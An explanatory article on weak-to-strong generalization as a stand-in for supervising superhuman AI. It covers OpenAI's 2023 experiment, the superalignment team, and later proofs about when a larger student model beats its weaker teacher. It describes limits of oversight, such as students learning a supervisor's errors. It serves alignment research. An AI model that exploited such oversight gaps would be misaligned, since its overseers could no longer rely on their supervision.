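# Zhiyuan Li's weak-to-strong theory and the supervision of superhuman models

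## OpenAI's 2023 experiment and the problem it stands in for

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model learns a task only from a weaker model's answers and ends up better at the task than the weaker model. OpenAI named and measured the effect in December 2023. Its researchers wanted a small, testable version of the larger problem of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They showed that the effect was common but could not explain it. Zhiyuan Li, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, is one of six researchers who later offered a mathematical explanation. Their paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025), proved that the effect arises even in very simple networks and that it has a limit.

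Companies train chatbots using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several responses to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The method depends on the raters being able to tell a good response from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the paper that reports OpenAI's experiment, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. The reviewer's feedback would still be informative, but training on it would also push the model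 toward the reviewer's mistakes.

### The superalignment programme

OpenAI uses the term *superalignment* for the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than their human supervisors. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work on it, led by Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set a goal of solving the core technical problem within four years and promised 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align stronger systems. To train this researcher on tasks that people cannot easily judge, they intended to have AI systems help with the judging, an approach known as scalable oversight. They also wanted to understand how models generalize from tasks people can supervise to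 tasks they cannot, and this interest led to the weak-to-strong experiment.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI confirmed that it had dissolved the group and moved its members to other work, according to Aletihad's *OpenAI disbands team devoted to artificial intelligence risks* (2024). The team still had about 25 members at the time. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised computing power and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

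OpenAI also funded part of the theory that its experiment called for. Together with the experiment, it announced Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme for outside research, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The programme offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and listed weak-to-strong generalization first among its topics. Li and his co-author Sanjeev Arora acknowledge support from an OpenAI superalignment grant. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan acknowledge the same kind of support in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), which develops a different explanation of the same effect.

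### The three-step experiment

In 2023 there was no broadly superhuman model to experiment on. Burns and colleagues put a small language model in the place of the human supervisor and a large one in the place of the superhuman system. For each task they then did three things:

1. They trained the *teacher*, a small model that had already learned from a large body of text, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on examples with true labels. The teacher then predicted labels for a second set of examples, which it had not seen.
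2. They trained the *student*, a much larger model, on that second set using only the teacher's predictions as labels. No true label entered the student's fine-tuning.
3. They trained a copy of the larger model on true labels. Its score served as a ceiling, a measure of what the larger model can do when the supervision is good.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lays out the same three steps as the usual procedure in the field.

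The result of a run is a single number, the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly, the ceiling model 90% and the student 75%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. The corresponding error rates of 40%, 10% and 25% give the same result, since (40 − 25) / (40 − 10) = 0.5. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show how good the student is in absolute terms. If the gap is narrow, a PGR of 0.8 can mean an improvement of only a point or two. Researchers still use the measure, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used it to score the company's AI research agents.

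All the language models in the experiment belonged to the GPT-4 family and shared an architecture and training data. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The teacher was a small model from this family, roughly as capable as GPT-2, though accounts of the experiment often say that GPT-2 itself taught GPT-4. The difference matters a little because a teacher and student trained on the same data may share more tendencies than two unrelated models would, and certainly more than a person and a machine.

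It was reasonable to expect either outcome. Training rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's labels, errors included, so even a capable student might learn to repeat the teacher's mistakes. On the other hand, a large pretrained model already has most of what it needs for the task. A model that can write complicated code plausibly also represents whether that code does what the user asked. The student then only has to learn from the labels which task to perform, and rough labels might be good enough for that.

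### Results on language, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues turned 22 public language datasets, on subjects from ethics to commonsense reasoning, into yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. With a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 as the student, the student typically recovered about half the performance gap. Students recovered more than 20% even when the teacher was very weak and the student was trained with many orders of magnitude more compute. The share recovered also rose with the size of the student. This was the most hopeful finding, because the gap between people and a superhuman model could be very wide.

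The results showed the opposite trend in chess, where the models had to name the best first move in puzzles from the website Lichess. PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers, and for any given teacher it fell as the student grew. In some cases, a student with a very weak teacher did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

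Since small gaps worked and large ones did not, the researchers tried crossing the large gap in small steps, a method called *bootstrapping*. A small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled fresh puzzles for the next, through two intermediate sizes up to the final student. Accuracy then kept rising with student size, where before it had levelled off. Alignment researchers have long hoped that people could align a slightly superhuman model in this way, and that this model would help align the next. The experiment gives the idea only limited support, since in preliminary trials bootstrapping helped a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

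Reward modelling was the task closest to actual alignment work. Using OpenAI's data, the models had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses human raters had preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller than the student.

The largest improvement came from a change to the training objective on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues added a term, the *auxiliary confidence loss*, that strengthens the student's own opinion:

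$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_{\text{teacher}}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here $f$ is the student's predicted probability, $f_{\text{teacher}}$ is the teacher's, and $\hat f$ is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits its target. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students. The student therefore learns only from the teacher at first. As $\alpha$ grows, the second term reinforces whichever answer the student already favors, even when that answer differs from the teacher's label.

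For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), reports that the resulting model typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. However, the method did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. It also set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which builds in knowledge of how often each answer is right and is practical only when there are few possible answers.

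### Students that learn their teacher's mistakes

Later theory focuses on how the student's accuracy changed during training. Accuracy on the true labels usually rose throughout when the gap between teacher and student was small, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then began to fall, well before the student had seen the whole training set once. The student was learning the pattern of its teacher's errors and applying it to new questions, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model memorizes examples it has seen many times. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the teacher's labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

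To see how much this lowered performance, Burns and colleagues looked back over each run and picked the moment when the student scored best on the true labels. Stopping there would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks, compared with training to the end, and about 5 on reward modelling. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be partly luck. More importantly, finding that moment takes true labels, which the supervisor is assumed not to have, so they call the procedure cheating. A substitute that needs no true labels, stopping when the student agrees best with the teacher on examples held back from training, recovered only part of the benefit and left the student about 10 points short on the language tasks.

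Medvedev and colleagues later proved that early stopping is essential in their simplified networks, and Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found the same early correction and later harm in a different kind of network when data is plentiful. The evidence for large language models is less clear. Burns and colleagues tried several other standard ways to keep a model from fitting its labels too closely, including stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), but saw no significant improvement. Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them. The researchers suggest that it may be hard for pretrained models to fit another model's mistakes, at least with limited data.

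If so, the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. OpenAI's researchers tested this with simple classifiers that read the internal features of a language model answering science questions. The teacher could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher exactly, and it improved on the teacher very little. The researchers then replaced the teacher's labels with true labels, flipping a random share of them to keep the overall accuracy the same. This time the student did far better than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn and cancel out over many examples. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce very different students, and it is not obvious which one a human supervisor would resemble.

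### Where the stand-in differs from the real problem

Burns and colleagues name two main differences between their setup and the one it represents, and both could make their results too optimistic. One is that superhuman models may imitate people easily. Training on human writing teaches a language model to predict what people think and say, whereas nobody trains one to predict a smaller model's mistakes. Such a student might learn its supervisor's opinion more easily than the truth. The researchers tested an extreme version by adding a sentence to each question that stated the teacher's answer. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The real effect should be milder, because a superhuman model would not find its supervisor's answer in the question, but the test shows that the good results depend heavily on imitation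 being difficult.

The other difference is that GPT-4's training data very probably contained science questions much like the ones in the experiment, with correct answers written by people. Nobody has written down superhuman answers. A future model might acquire superhuman knowledge in another way, such as through reinforcement learning, and that knowledge could be harder to draw out. A small test with images is somewhat reassuring. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled pictures for a classifier built on DINO, a newer vision model that had learned from images without any labels. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. So a student can surpass its teacher on a task whose answers it has never seen, although people are still good at sorting photographs into familiar categories.

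They warned that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. The reward-modelling result is the best evidence for this, since RLHF depends on reward modelling. An extra round of training on the text of the conversations, with the human preferences removed, raised PGR on that task by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the ideal moment brought PGR to between 30 and 40%, but, as before, choosing that moment required the true labels.

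## Why a larger student can beat its teacher, and by how much

Burns and colleagues suspected that their students did well because pretraining had already taught them most of what each task required. Medvedev and colleagues proved that a student that starts with no knowledge of the task can still beat its teacher when its only advantage is its larger size.

Marko Medvedev and Kaifeng Lyu are equal first authors of the paper, which they wrote with Dingli Yu, Sanjeev Arora, Zhiyuan Li and Nathan Srebro. Li, an assistant professor at TTIC, works on the theory of deep learning. In October 2026 he was on leave at Meta Superintelligence Labs. He and Arora received their OpenAI grant in April 2024, when 50 of 2,700 applicants won funding, according to TTIC's *Research Highlight*.

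### Two networks that differ only in width

Both teacher and student are random feature networks, which have two layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a set of random weights $u_i$ and passes the result through a fixed function $\sigma$. These weights never change. The second layer adds up the units' outputs using weights $w_i$, and training adjusts only these:

$$f(x) = \frac{w_1\,\sigma(u_1 \cdot x) + \dots + w_m\,\sigma(u_m \cdot x)}{\sqrt{m}}$$

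The number of units, $m$, is the network's width. In the main version of the model, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Since the first layer is fixed, training amounts to linear regression on the units' outputs. This makes the model, unlike GPT-4, simple enough to analyze exactly.

The teacher learns from unlimited data with true labels, so it becomes the best predictor its features allow, and its only error comes from having too few units. The student has far more units, infinitely many in the simplest version of the analysis. Its second-layer weights start at zero, and gradient flow (gradient descent in infinitely small steps) trains them to fit the teacher's labels. The student also has unlimited data, but it never sees a true label.

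The teacher's error $L_{TE}$ and the student's error $L_{ST}$ are average squared distances from the true answers, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. An infinitely wide student trained on true labels would reach zero error, provided that such a network can represent the target. This zero error is the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered is $1 - L_{ST}/L_{TE}$.

### How early stopping removes the teacher's errors

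Any function of the input is a sum of basic patterns, much as a musical chord is a sum of pure tones. Mathematicians call these patterns directions, because a function is then like a point whose coordinates are the amounts of each pattern it contains. The infinitely wide student learns every direction separately and at its own speed. After training for a time $t$, its predictions are

$$f_{\text{student}}(t) = \sum_k \left(1 - e^{-\lambda_k t}\right) c_k\, e_k$$

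where $e_k$ is a direction, $c_k$ is the amount of it in the teacher's predictions, and $\lambda_k$ is the speed at which the student learns it. The factor $1 - e^{-\lambda_k t}$ starts at 0 and rises toward 1. Suppose one direction is a hundred times faster than another. By the time the student has learned 99% of the fast one ($\lambda_k t = 5$), it has learned only about 5% of the slow one.

The student learns simple patterns faster than complex ones. When the inputs lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the directions of a ReLU network can be grouped by degree into linear patterns, quadratic patterns, patterns of degree four and so on, with no odd degrees above one. The student takes about $d$ times as long to learn a quadratic pattern as a linear one, and about $d^2$ times as long to learn a pattern of degree four as a quadratic one.

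If the true function is reasonably simple, it lies in the fast directions, while most of the teacher's error lies in the slow ones. The teacher has to build the target from a limited number of random units, each of which contains complicated patterns as well as simple ones. The complicated patterns would cancel if there were enough units, but the teacher has too few, so its output has the right overall shape but also has kinks, like a curve made from short straight sticks. The student learns the overall shape first, so if training stops before it learns the kinks, it ends up closer to the truth than the labels it learned from.

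If training continues, every factor approaches 1 and the student reproduces the teacher exactly. The accuracy of OpenAI's student models similarly rose and then fell when the gap between teacher and student was large.

The student can beat its teacher only if it learns some directions faster than others. If it learned them all equally fast, it would be a scaled-down copy of the teacher throughout training, and scaling down the best predictor available from a set of features only makes it worse. Width helps because a narrow student would add kinks of its own.

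### A worked example

If an optimal teacher has error $L$, its predictions equal $(1-L)$ times the truth plus noise of size $L(1-L)$ that is unrelated to the truth. This holds because the teacher is the best predictor its features allow, so its error is uncorrelated with its predictions. Understating the truth contributes $L^2$ to the teacher's error and the noise contributes $L(1-L)$, which add up to $L$.

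If the truth lies entirely in fast directions and the noise entirely in slow ones, a student stopped at the right moment fully learns the teacher's labels along the fast directions and learns none of the noise. Its predictions are then $(1-L)$ times the truth, and its error is $L^2$.

For a teacher with an error of 0.2, the understatement accounts for 0.04 and the noise for 0.16. The student drops the noise, so its error falls to 0.04, a PGR of 0.8. A teacher with an error of 0.9 does only slightly better than predicting zero every time. The understatement accounts for 0.81 of its error and the noise for 0.09, so a student that drops all the noise still has an error of 0.81, a PGR of 0.1. The PGR in this example is always $1-L$, so a larger student recovers most of the gap only when its teacher is already good.

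Multiplying the student's predictions by $1/(1-L)$ would correct the understatement. But $L$ can't be determined from the teacher's labels, and in each direction the student's predictions approach those labels without going past them.

### The gain in real random networks

In a real random network the truth and the noise do not separate perfectly, so showing that a student can come close to the idealised result requires a proof. For ReLU networks, Medvedev and colleagues proved that a student whose training stops at the right time has an error of at most about $L_{TE}^{1.49}$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For networks with linear units, where $\sigma(z) = z$, the exponent is 2, as in the worked example. If the constants are near 1, a teacher with an error of 0.01 would give a student an error of about 0.001 under the first bound and 0.0001 under the second. In both cases PGR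 approaches 1 as the teacher improves.

The ReLU theorem assumes Gaussian universality, which means that errors can be calculated as if the outputs of the random units were Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with the same correlations. The assumption is plausible because each output depends on many nearly independent random quantities, and mathematicians have proved versions of it for related models.

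Simulations suggested that the ReLU exponent was too conservative. Medvedev and colleagues fitted power laws to the errors of simulated networks and found exponents of 1.85 for ReLU and 2.03 for linear units. Other fits in their paper gave 1.55 and 1.90, so the figures are not very precise.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, made the ReLU theory agree with these simulations. They used the same model, as Srebro had suggested, and replaced the random networks with non-random formulas that should match them closely in high dimensions. For a target made of patterns of a single degree, the formulas give an exponent of exactly 2. They also split the student's error into the same two parts as in the worked example. The understatement shrinks during training while the noise grows, and the best time to stop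 is near the point where the two are equal.

This result also depends on Gaussian universality and on the formulas describing real networks accurately. The formulas closely matched simulations with 8, 16 and 28 input dimensions. The older theorem is still useful because it applies to a fixed number of dimensions as the teacher grows wider, whereas Oliveira and Paquette let the number of dimensions grow with the teacher's width. Where the two analyses overlap, the newer one is sharper. For a quadratic target, the older bound guarantees an improvement only if the teacher has more than about $d^4$ units, while under the newer formulas anything well above $d^2$ is enough. With 100 input dimensions, $d^4$ is a hundred million and $d^2$ is ten thousand. The exponent of 1.49 therefore seems to come more from the method of proof than from the networks themselves.

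The same formulas indicate that the stopping time can be wrong by a wide margin, at least when the target is as simple as a quadratic. If the teacher has $d^5$ units, a student that stops once it has learned the quadratic patterns ends up with roughly the square of its teacher's error. If it trains about $d^2$ times as long, until it has also learned the patterns of degree four, its error is roughly the teacher's error raised to the power 5/3, which is still a large gain. The gain disappears, up to a constant factor, only when the student learns patterns of degree six, which are too numerous for a teacher of this size to represent.

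More complicated targets narrow the margin. If the target also has a very small part of degree four, the student must train long enough to learn it, and by then it has also learned some of the teacher's noise. The best possible exponent in Oliveira and Paquette's example is then 5/3. The result is worse if the teacher has only $d^3$ units and cannot learn the degree-four part at all. If that part makes up about $1/d$ of the target, the teacher and the best student both have error around $1/d$. No stopping time gives more than a constant-factor improvement, because removing noise from the teacher's labels does not recover a part of the target that is missing from them.

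### A limit for every student of this kind

Medvedev and colleagues also proved that no choice of student or stopping time can do much better than squaring the teacher's error:

$$L_{ST} \;\ge\; \frac{\left(\sqrt{1+3L_{TE}} - \sqrt{1-L_{TE}}\right)^2}{4} \;\ge\; \frac{3}{4}\,L_{TE}^2$$

The proof treats each predictor as a point in space, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. The predictor that always answers zero is the point 0. The truth $f^*$ is at distance 1 from 0, the teacher $f_T$ is at distance $\sqrt{L_{TE}}$ from the truth, and the student is at distance $\sqrt{L_{ST}}$ from the truth.

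1. The teacher is *shrinkage-optimal*, meaning that scaling its predictions down toward zero cannot bring them closer to its training labels, which here are the truth. Seen from $f_T$, the directions to 0 and to $f^*$ must therefore form an angle of at least 90 degrees. The points with this property fill a ball whose diameter runs from 0 to $f^*$, so the teacher lies in that ball.
2. The student is shrinkage-optimal too, but its training labels are the teacher's predictions. Each of its factors $1 - e^{-\lambda_k t}$ lies between 0 and 1, so scaling it down only moves it further from those labels. It therefore lies in a ball whose diameter runs from 0 to $f_T$.
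3. The student can be no closer to the truth than the nearest point of its ball. That distance is the distance from $f^*$ to the ball's centre, $f_T/2$, minus the radius. Write $n$ for the squared length of $f_T$. The formula for the median of a triangle then gives

$$\sqrt{L_{ST}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{1+L_{TE}}{2} - \frac{n}{4}} \;-\; \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}$$

4. The right-hand side gets smaller as $n$ grows. The angle in step 1 is at least 90 degrees, so $n + L_{TE}$ is at most 1 and $n$ is at most $1 - L_{TE}$. Putting in this largest value and squaring gives the bound.

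The table compares the limit with the idealised student that drops all of its teacher's noise.

| Teacher error | Error of the idealised student | Its PGR | Lowest error the limit allows | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.000099 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.034 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

For good teachers the two are almost the same, so dropping the noise is close to the best a student can do. In Oliveira and Paquette's formulas the floor is slightly higher, at exactly $L_{TE}^2$, for any target and any stopping time. A fitted exponent of 2.03 is consistent with both floors, because a curve fitted over a limited range of errors can be a little steeper than the long-run trend.

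The proof uses no information about the student's features, so the limit holds even if extensive pretraining has made the student's first layer far more informative than the teacher's. It does require that training change only the last layer and start it from zero. Under these conditions, the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does. Medvedev and colleagues say that a strong student cannot "boost" a teacher barely better than chance into an accurate predictor. A student whose last layer starts from other values can escape the limit.

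The limit also requires a well-trained teacher. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied teachers that learn from a finite number of noisy labels, using a penalty on large weights to avoid fitting the noise. If the penalty is too small, the teacher still fits the noise. Scaling down its predictions would then improve them, so the teacher is not shrinkage-optimal and the ball argument no longer applies. In some cases, such a teacher's error never approaches zero, however many examples it sees. Yet Wu and colleagues showed that a student trained only on this teacher's labels, with a suitable width and penalty of its own, can improve at the fastest rate any method could guarantee from the teacher's original data.

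When the teacher had the best width and penalty, the student's error fell no faster than the teacher's as the amount of data grew. This is compatible with the gains Medvedev and colleagues proved. Their teacher is the best possible for its width but has too few units, and the student makes up for that shortage.

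## How other theories explain the same effect

The student that Medvedev and colleagues analysed can copy its teacher perfectly, and it outperforms it only if training stops early enough. Two theories from 2024 instead consider students that fit the teacher's labels as closely as they can, and give different reasons why such students may still avoid some of the teacher's errors.

### Errors the student cannot express

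Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that the student picks, from a fixed set of functions, the one closest to the teacher's labels in average squared distance. The set must contain the true function and be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its functions. Both conditions are plausible when a large pretrained network already has good internal features and fine-tuning changes only its last linear layer. The theorem places no condition on the teacher.

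The *misfit* is the average squared distance between the trained student's predictions and the teacher's labels. Charikar and colleagues proved that the student improves on its teacher by at least this amount:

$$L_{ST} \;\le\; L_{TE} - \text{misfit}$$

The proof again treats predictors as points in space, with the truth at $f^*$, the teacher at $f_T$ and the student at $f_S$.

1. The student is the point of its set that lies closest to $f_T$.
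2. The set is convex and contains both $f_S$ and $f^*$, so it contains the straight line between them. If the angle at $f_S$ between the directions to $f_T$ and $f^*$ were less than 90 degrees, a short step along this line would bring the student closer to the teacher. No closer point exists, so the angle is at least 90 degrees.
3. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the side opposite it is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. This is Pythagoras's theorem, with equality at exactly 90 degrees. The three squared sides are the teacher's error, the student's error and the misfit, which gives the inequality.

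The teacher described earlier has an error of 0.2, and its predictions are 0.8 times the truth plus noise of size 0.16. If the student can express only multiples of the truth, its best fit to the teacher's labels is 0.8 times the truth, and its misfit is the remaining noise, 0.16. The student's own error is 0.04, so its gain over the teacher is also 0.16.

If the truth lies slightly outside the set, or the student sees a limited number of labels, the inequality still holds, but with added error terms. To see how much these terms matter, Charikar and colleagues ran experiments in which an eight-layer network supplied the student's features and a two-layer network the teacher's. Over 100 artificial tasks, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. They found largely the same pattern when small transformers taught a bigger one to predict molecular properties, and when small language models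 taught larger ones to score school essays and French reviews of public services.

The requirement that the student can express the truth turned out to be essential. When the eight-layer network taught the two-layer one, the misfit matched how much *worse* the student was than its teacher. The same happened in the original arrangement when the networks had little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned the poorer features. Misfit can be measured without true labels, but it doesn't show on its own whether the student has improved.

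*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification. A version of Pythagoras's theorem also holds for Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes both squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between probability distributions. When KL divergence measures the misfit, the student's cross-entropy on the true answers is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit. The guarantee requires an unusual training objective that swaps the normal places of the student's predictions and the teacher's labels in the KL formula. The student also has to average the outputs of $k$ separate final layers, because the functions that a single final layer can express do not form a convex set. This adds an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$.

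Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the method with GPT-2 as the teacher and three larger versions of GPT-2 as students. The students had a lower loss than the teacher on all four language datasets, and the loss fell further as the misfit grew. But the gain was smaller than the misfit. One important reason was that even students trained on true labels could not fit the tasks exactly, so the truth was not in the set. The guarantee also covers only the loss, and a lower loss does not always mean more correct answers.

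### Choosing between teachers

The teacher's error minus the misfit is an upper bound on the student's error, so Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing among several teachers by training a student on each one's labels and keeping the student with the lowest bound. They tested this rule with eight teachers on three molecular datasets. It found the best student on two of them, but on the third it picked a student with an error of 5.0 when the best had 3.8. Some of the bounds were negative, which is impossible for a squared error, so the error terms in the bound were clearly not small. The rule also requires the teacher's true error, and anyone with enough true labels to measure that could usually measure the students' errors directly.

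The most accurate teacher may not produce the best student, as Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (the first author is Romano Li, not Zhiyuan Li). They study squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. These include Charikar's students with a linear last layer and students that stop training early, as in Medvedev and colleagues' model. Only the part of the teacher's errors that survives the student's training affects the student's error. In one pair of examples, both teachers have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 6 when the teacher's largest errors lie in directions the student can express and 3 when they don't. The student's error can exceed the teacher's because the student also cannot express part of the truth.

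No amount of unlabelled data is enough to tell which case applies. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds with the same inputs, teachers and student but different true answers. Training on the first teacher's labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. A few true labels help a great deal. With $n$ of them, the expected extra error from weighting $m$ teachers imperfectly is at most proportional to $(m-1)/n$, regardless of how many features the student has. Their experiments use only synthetic data, so it is unclear how often the most accurate teacher is the wrong choice in practice.

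### Errors that conflict with similar examples

Lang and colleagues study classification with a teacher that may leave some examples unlabelled. Suppose the teacher labels a film review positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". It wrongly labels a glowing review that mentions a "horrible" villain as negative, but correctly labels a paraphrase that calls the film "incredible" as positive. A student that treats the two reviews alike can copy the mistake on the first only by disagreeing with the teacher's correct label on the second. If most labels are correct, copying the mistakes makes the student fit the teacher's labels worse overall.

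Turning this into a theorem requires a definition of similarity. Each example has a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases, and a student is consistent at an example if it gives all the neighbours the same answer. Within one class, let $G$ be the examples that the teacher labels correctly and $B$ those it labels wrongly. *Expansion* means that sets of correctly labelled examples have many wrongly labelled neighbours:

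$$P(\text{neighbours of } U \mid B) \;>\; c\,P(U \mid G)$$

for every set $U$ in $G$ above some minimum size. If $c = 0.8$ and $U$ makes up half of the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours include more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. The condition has to hold only for sets on which some possible student is both right and consistent.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of the class that the teacher labels wrongly, which must be less than half. Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 applies to any student $f$ that is mostly consistent and does not disagree with the teacher too often:

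$$\mathrm{err}(f, \text{truth}) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}(f, \text{teacher}) + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,P(f \text{ inconsistent})$$

Here $\mathrm{err}(f, \text{teacher})$ is how often the student disagrees with the teacher's labels. Without any assumptions, the student's error could be as high as this disagreement plus $\alpha$, since it might copy every mistake and also reject some correct labels. Expansion shrinks the second term and makes it negative once $c$ is above 2/3. The last term is the amount that inconsistency adds to the bound. A more general version of the theorem requires only that the student agree with itself on most neighbours, which is more realistic for ordinary neural networks.

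The same approach explains how a student can learn to handle examples that the teacher skipped. If these examples have enough labelled neighbours, with correct and incorrect labels in roughly the right proportions, a consistent student that fits the labels well must also do well on the skipped examples. In the ideal case, where $c = 1$ and the student is always consistent, the student makes no errors on these examples if it disagrees with the teacher exactly as often as the teacher is wrong.

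Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, using the two-word rule as the teacher. The student was a linear classifier that used features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. The table gives the worst results from five training runs on the reviews that the rule labelled.

| Reviews | Wrong labels from the teacher | Measured expansion $c$ | Bound on student error | Student error |
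|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than its labels on positive ones, where the bound gave no reason to expect an improvement. (The bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the theorem, since the formula above gives 9% for the negative reviews if one ignores inconsistency.) The teacher gave no labels to reviews that contained neither word, or both equally often. On these, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative reviews and 29% of the positive ones.

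This is one small test, and the bounds are estimates because finding the set with the worst expansion is computationally infeasible. Lang and colleagues instead trained many students and took the lowest value they found. Still, the theory correctly separated a case where the student improved from one where it did not. It also shows why the student's features matter. A classifier that just counts words could fit the labels perfectly by relying only on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then repeat every mistake and be useless on the remaining reviews.

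### How the explanations fit together

The theories differ in what prevents the student from copying its teacher's errors.

| Theory | Why the student does not copy the errors | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | It cannot express them | The student can express the truth |
| Lang and colleagues | It cannot fit them and stay consistent | Wrongly labelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours |
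| Medvedev and colleagues | It has not learned them yet | The student learns the truth faster than the errors |

Disagreement with the teacher's labels lowers the bound on the student's error in Charikar's theorem but raises it in Lang's, because the two theorems make different assumptions about the student. Charikar's student already fits the labels as closely as it can, so it departs from them only where it has to, and the geometry guarantees that this moves it toward the truth. Lang's theorem covers any sufficiently consistent student, including one that departs from correct labels for no good reason.

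Charikar's theorem doesn't guarantee any gain for the student in Medvedev and colleagues' model if that student trains to the end. An infinitely wide student can express everything its teacher can, so the closest function to the teacher's labels is the teacher itself, and the misfit is zero. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that the same is true of their version. The fully trained student does in fact gain nothing, and there was very little gain in OpenAI's test with simple classifiers, where the student could also reproduce its teacher exactly.

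The theorem does not apply directly to a student that stops early, because such a student has not yet found the closest function. In the idealised example, though, the two theories lead to the same predictions. A student that has fully learned the fast directions and none of the slow ones ends up with the same function as if it could express only the fast ones, so early stopping acts as a temporary limit on what the student can express.

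Medvedev and colleagues' lower limit on the student's error, roughly the square of the teacher's error, also applies to Charikar's students under two conditions. First, the student's set of functions must include the one that always predicts zero, which is true for a linear last layer. Because the set is convex, it then contains every scaled-down copy of the student, and none of these can be closer to the labels than the student itself. Second, the teacher must be shrinkage-optimal, meaning that scaling down its predictions would not reduce its error. Charikar's theorem does not require this. Suppose a teacher predicts the exact truth plus noise of size 0.2 that the student cannot express. The student then recovers the truth perfectly, although the limit for a teacher with an error of 0.2 would be 0.034. The limit does not apply because this teacher could have reduced its own error to 0.167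 by multiplying its predictions by 5/6.

### Accurate classifiers from nearly random teachers

In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) proved a result that appears to contradict the limit. Their teacher's accuracy on yes-or-no questions approaches 50% as the problem grows, yet a student that learns only from the teacher's answers can approach 100%. The student could also have copied the teacher exactly.

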